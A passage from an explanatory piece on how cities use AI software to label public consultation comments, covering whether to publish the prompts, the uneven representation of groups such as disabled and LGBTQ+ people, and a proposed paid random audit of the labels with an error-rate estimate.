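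Mushkani proposes publishing who wrote the prompts and what changed, but restricting the prompt text where full publication would help attackers. Secrecy may be necessary for security instructions, but it is harder to justify for a list of themes, because it does little to stop an organised letter-writing campaign and prevents everyone else from noticing that the list omits benches.

A right to check also favours people who know how to use it. In São Paulo, most appeals came from districts with well-organised councils. Mushkani's pilot recruited through groups for disabled people, immigrants and LGBTQ+ people, yet its prompts were still uneven, with 7.6% mentioning wheelchairs and only around 1% mentioning LGBTQ+ or Indigenous people. Consultation Guru also points out that analysing responses more accurately doesn't make the respondents more representative.

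A city could reduce this advantage by paying 200 randomly chosen respondents to check how the software labelled their comments, instead of waiting for complaints. If 20 of them found a mistake, the error rate for all respondents would probably be between 7% and 15%. This estimate would include people who would never file an appeal, and it would show how often respondents disagree with the labels on their own comments. The check wouldn't reach residents who never responded, and none of the governments in these cases has tried it.
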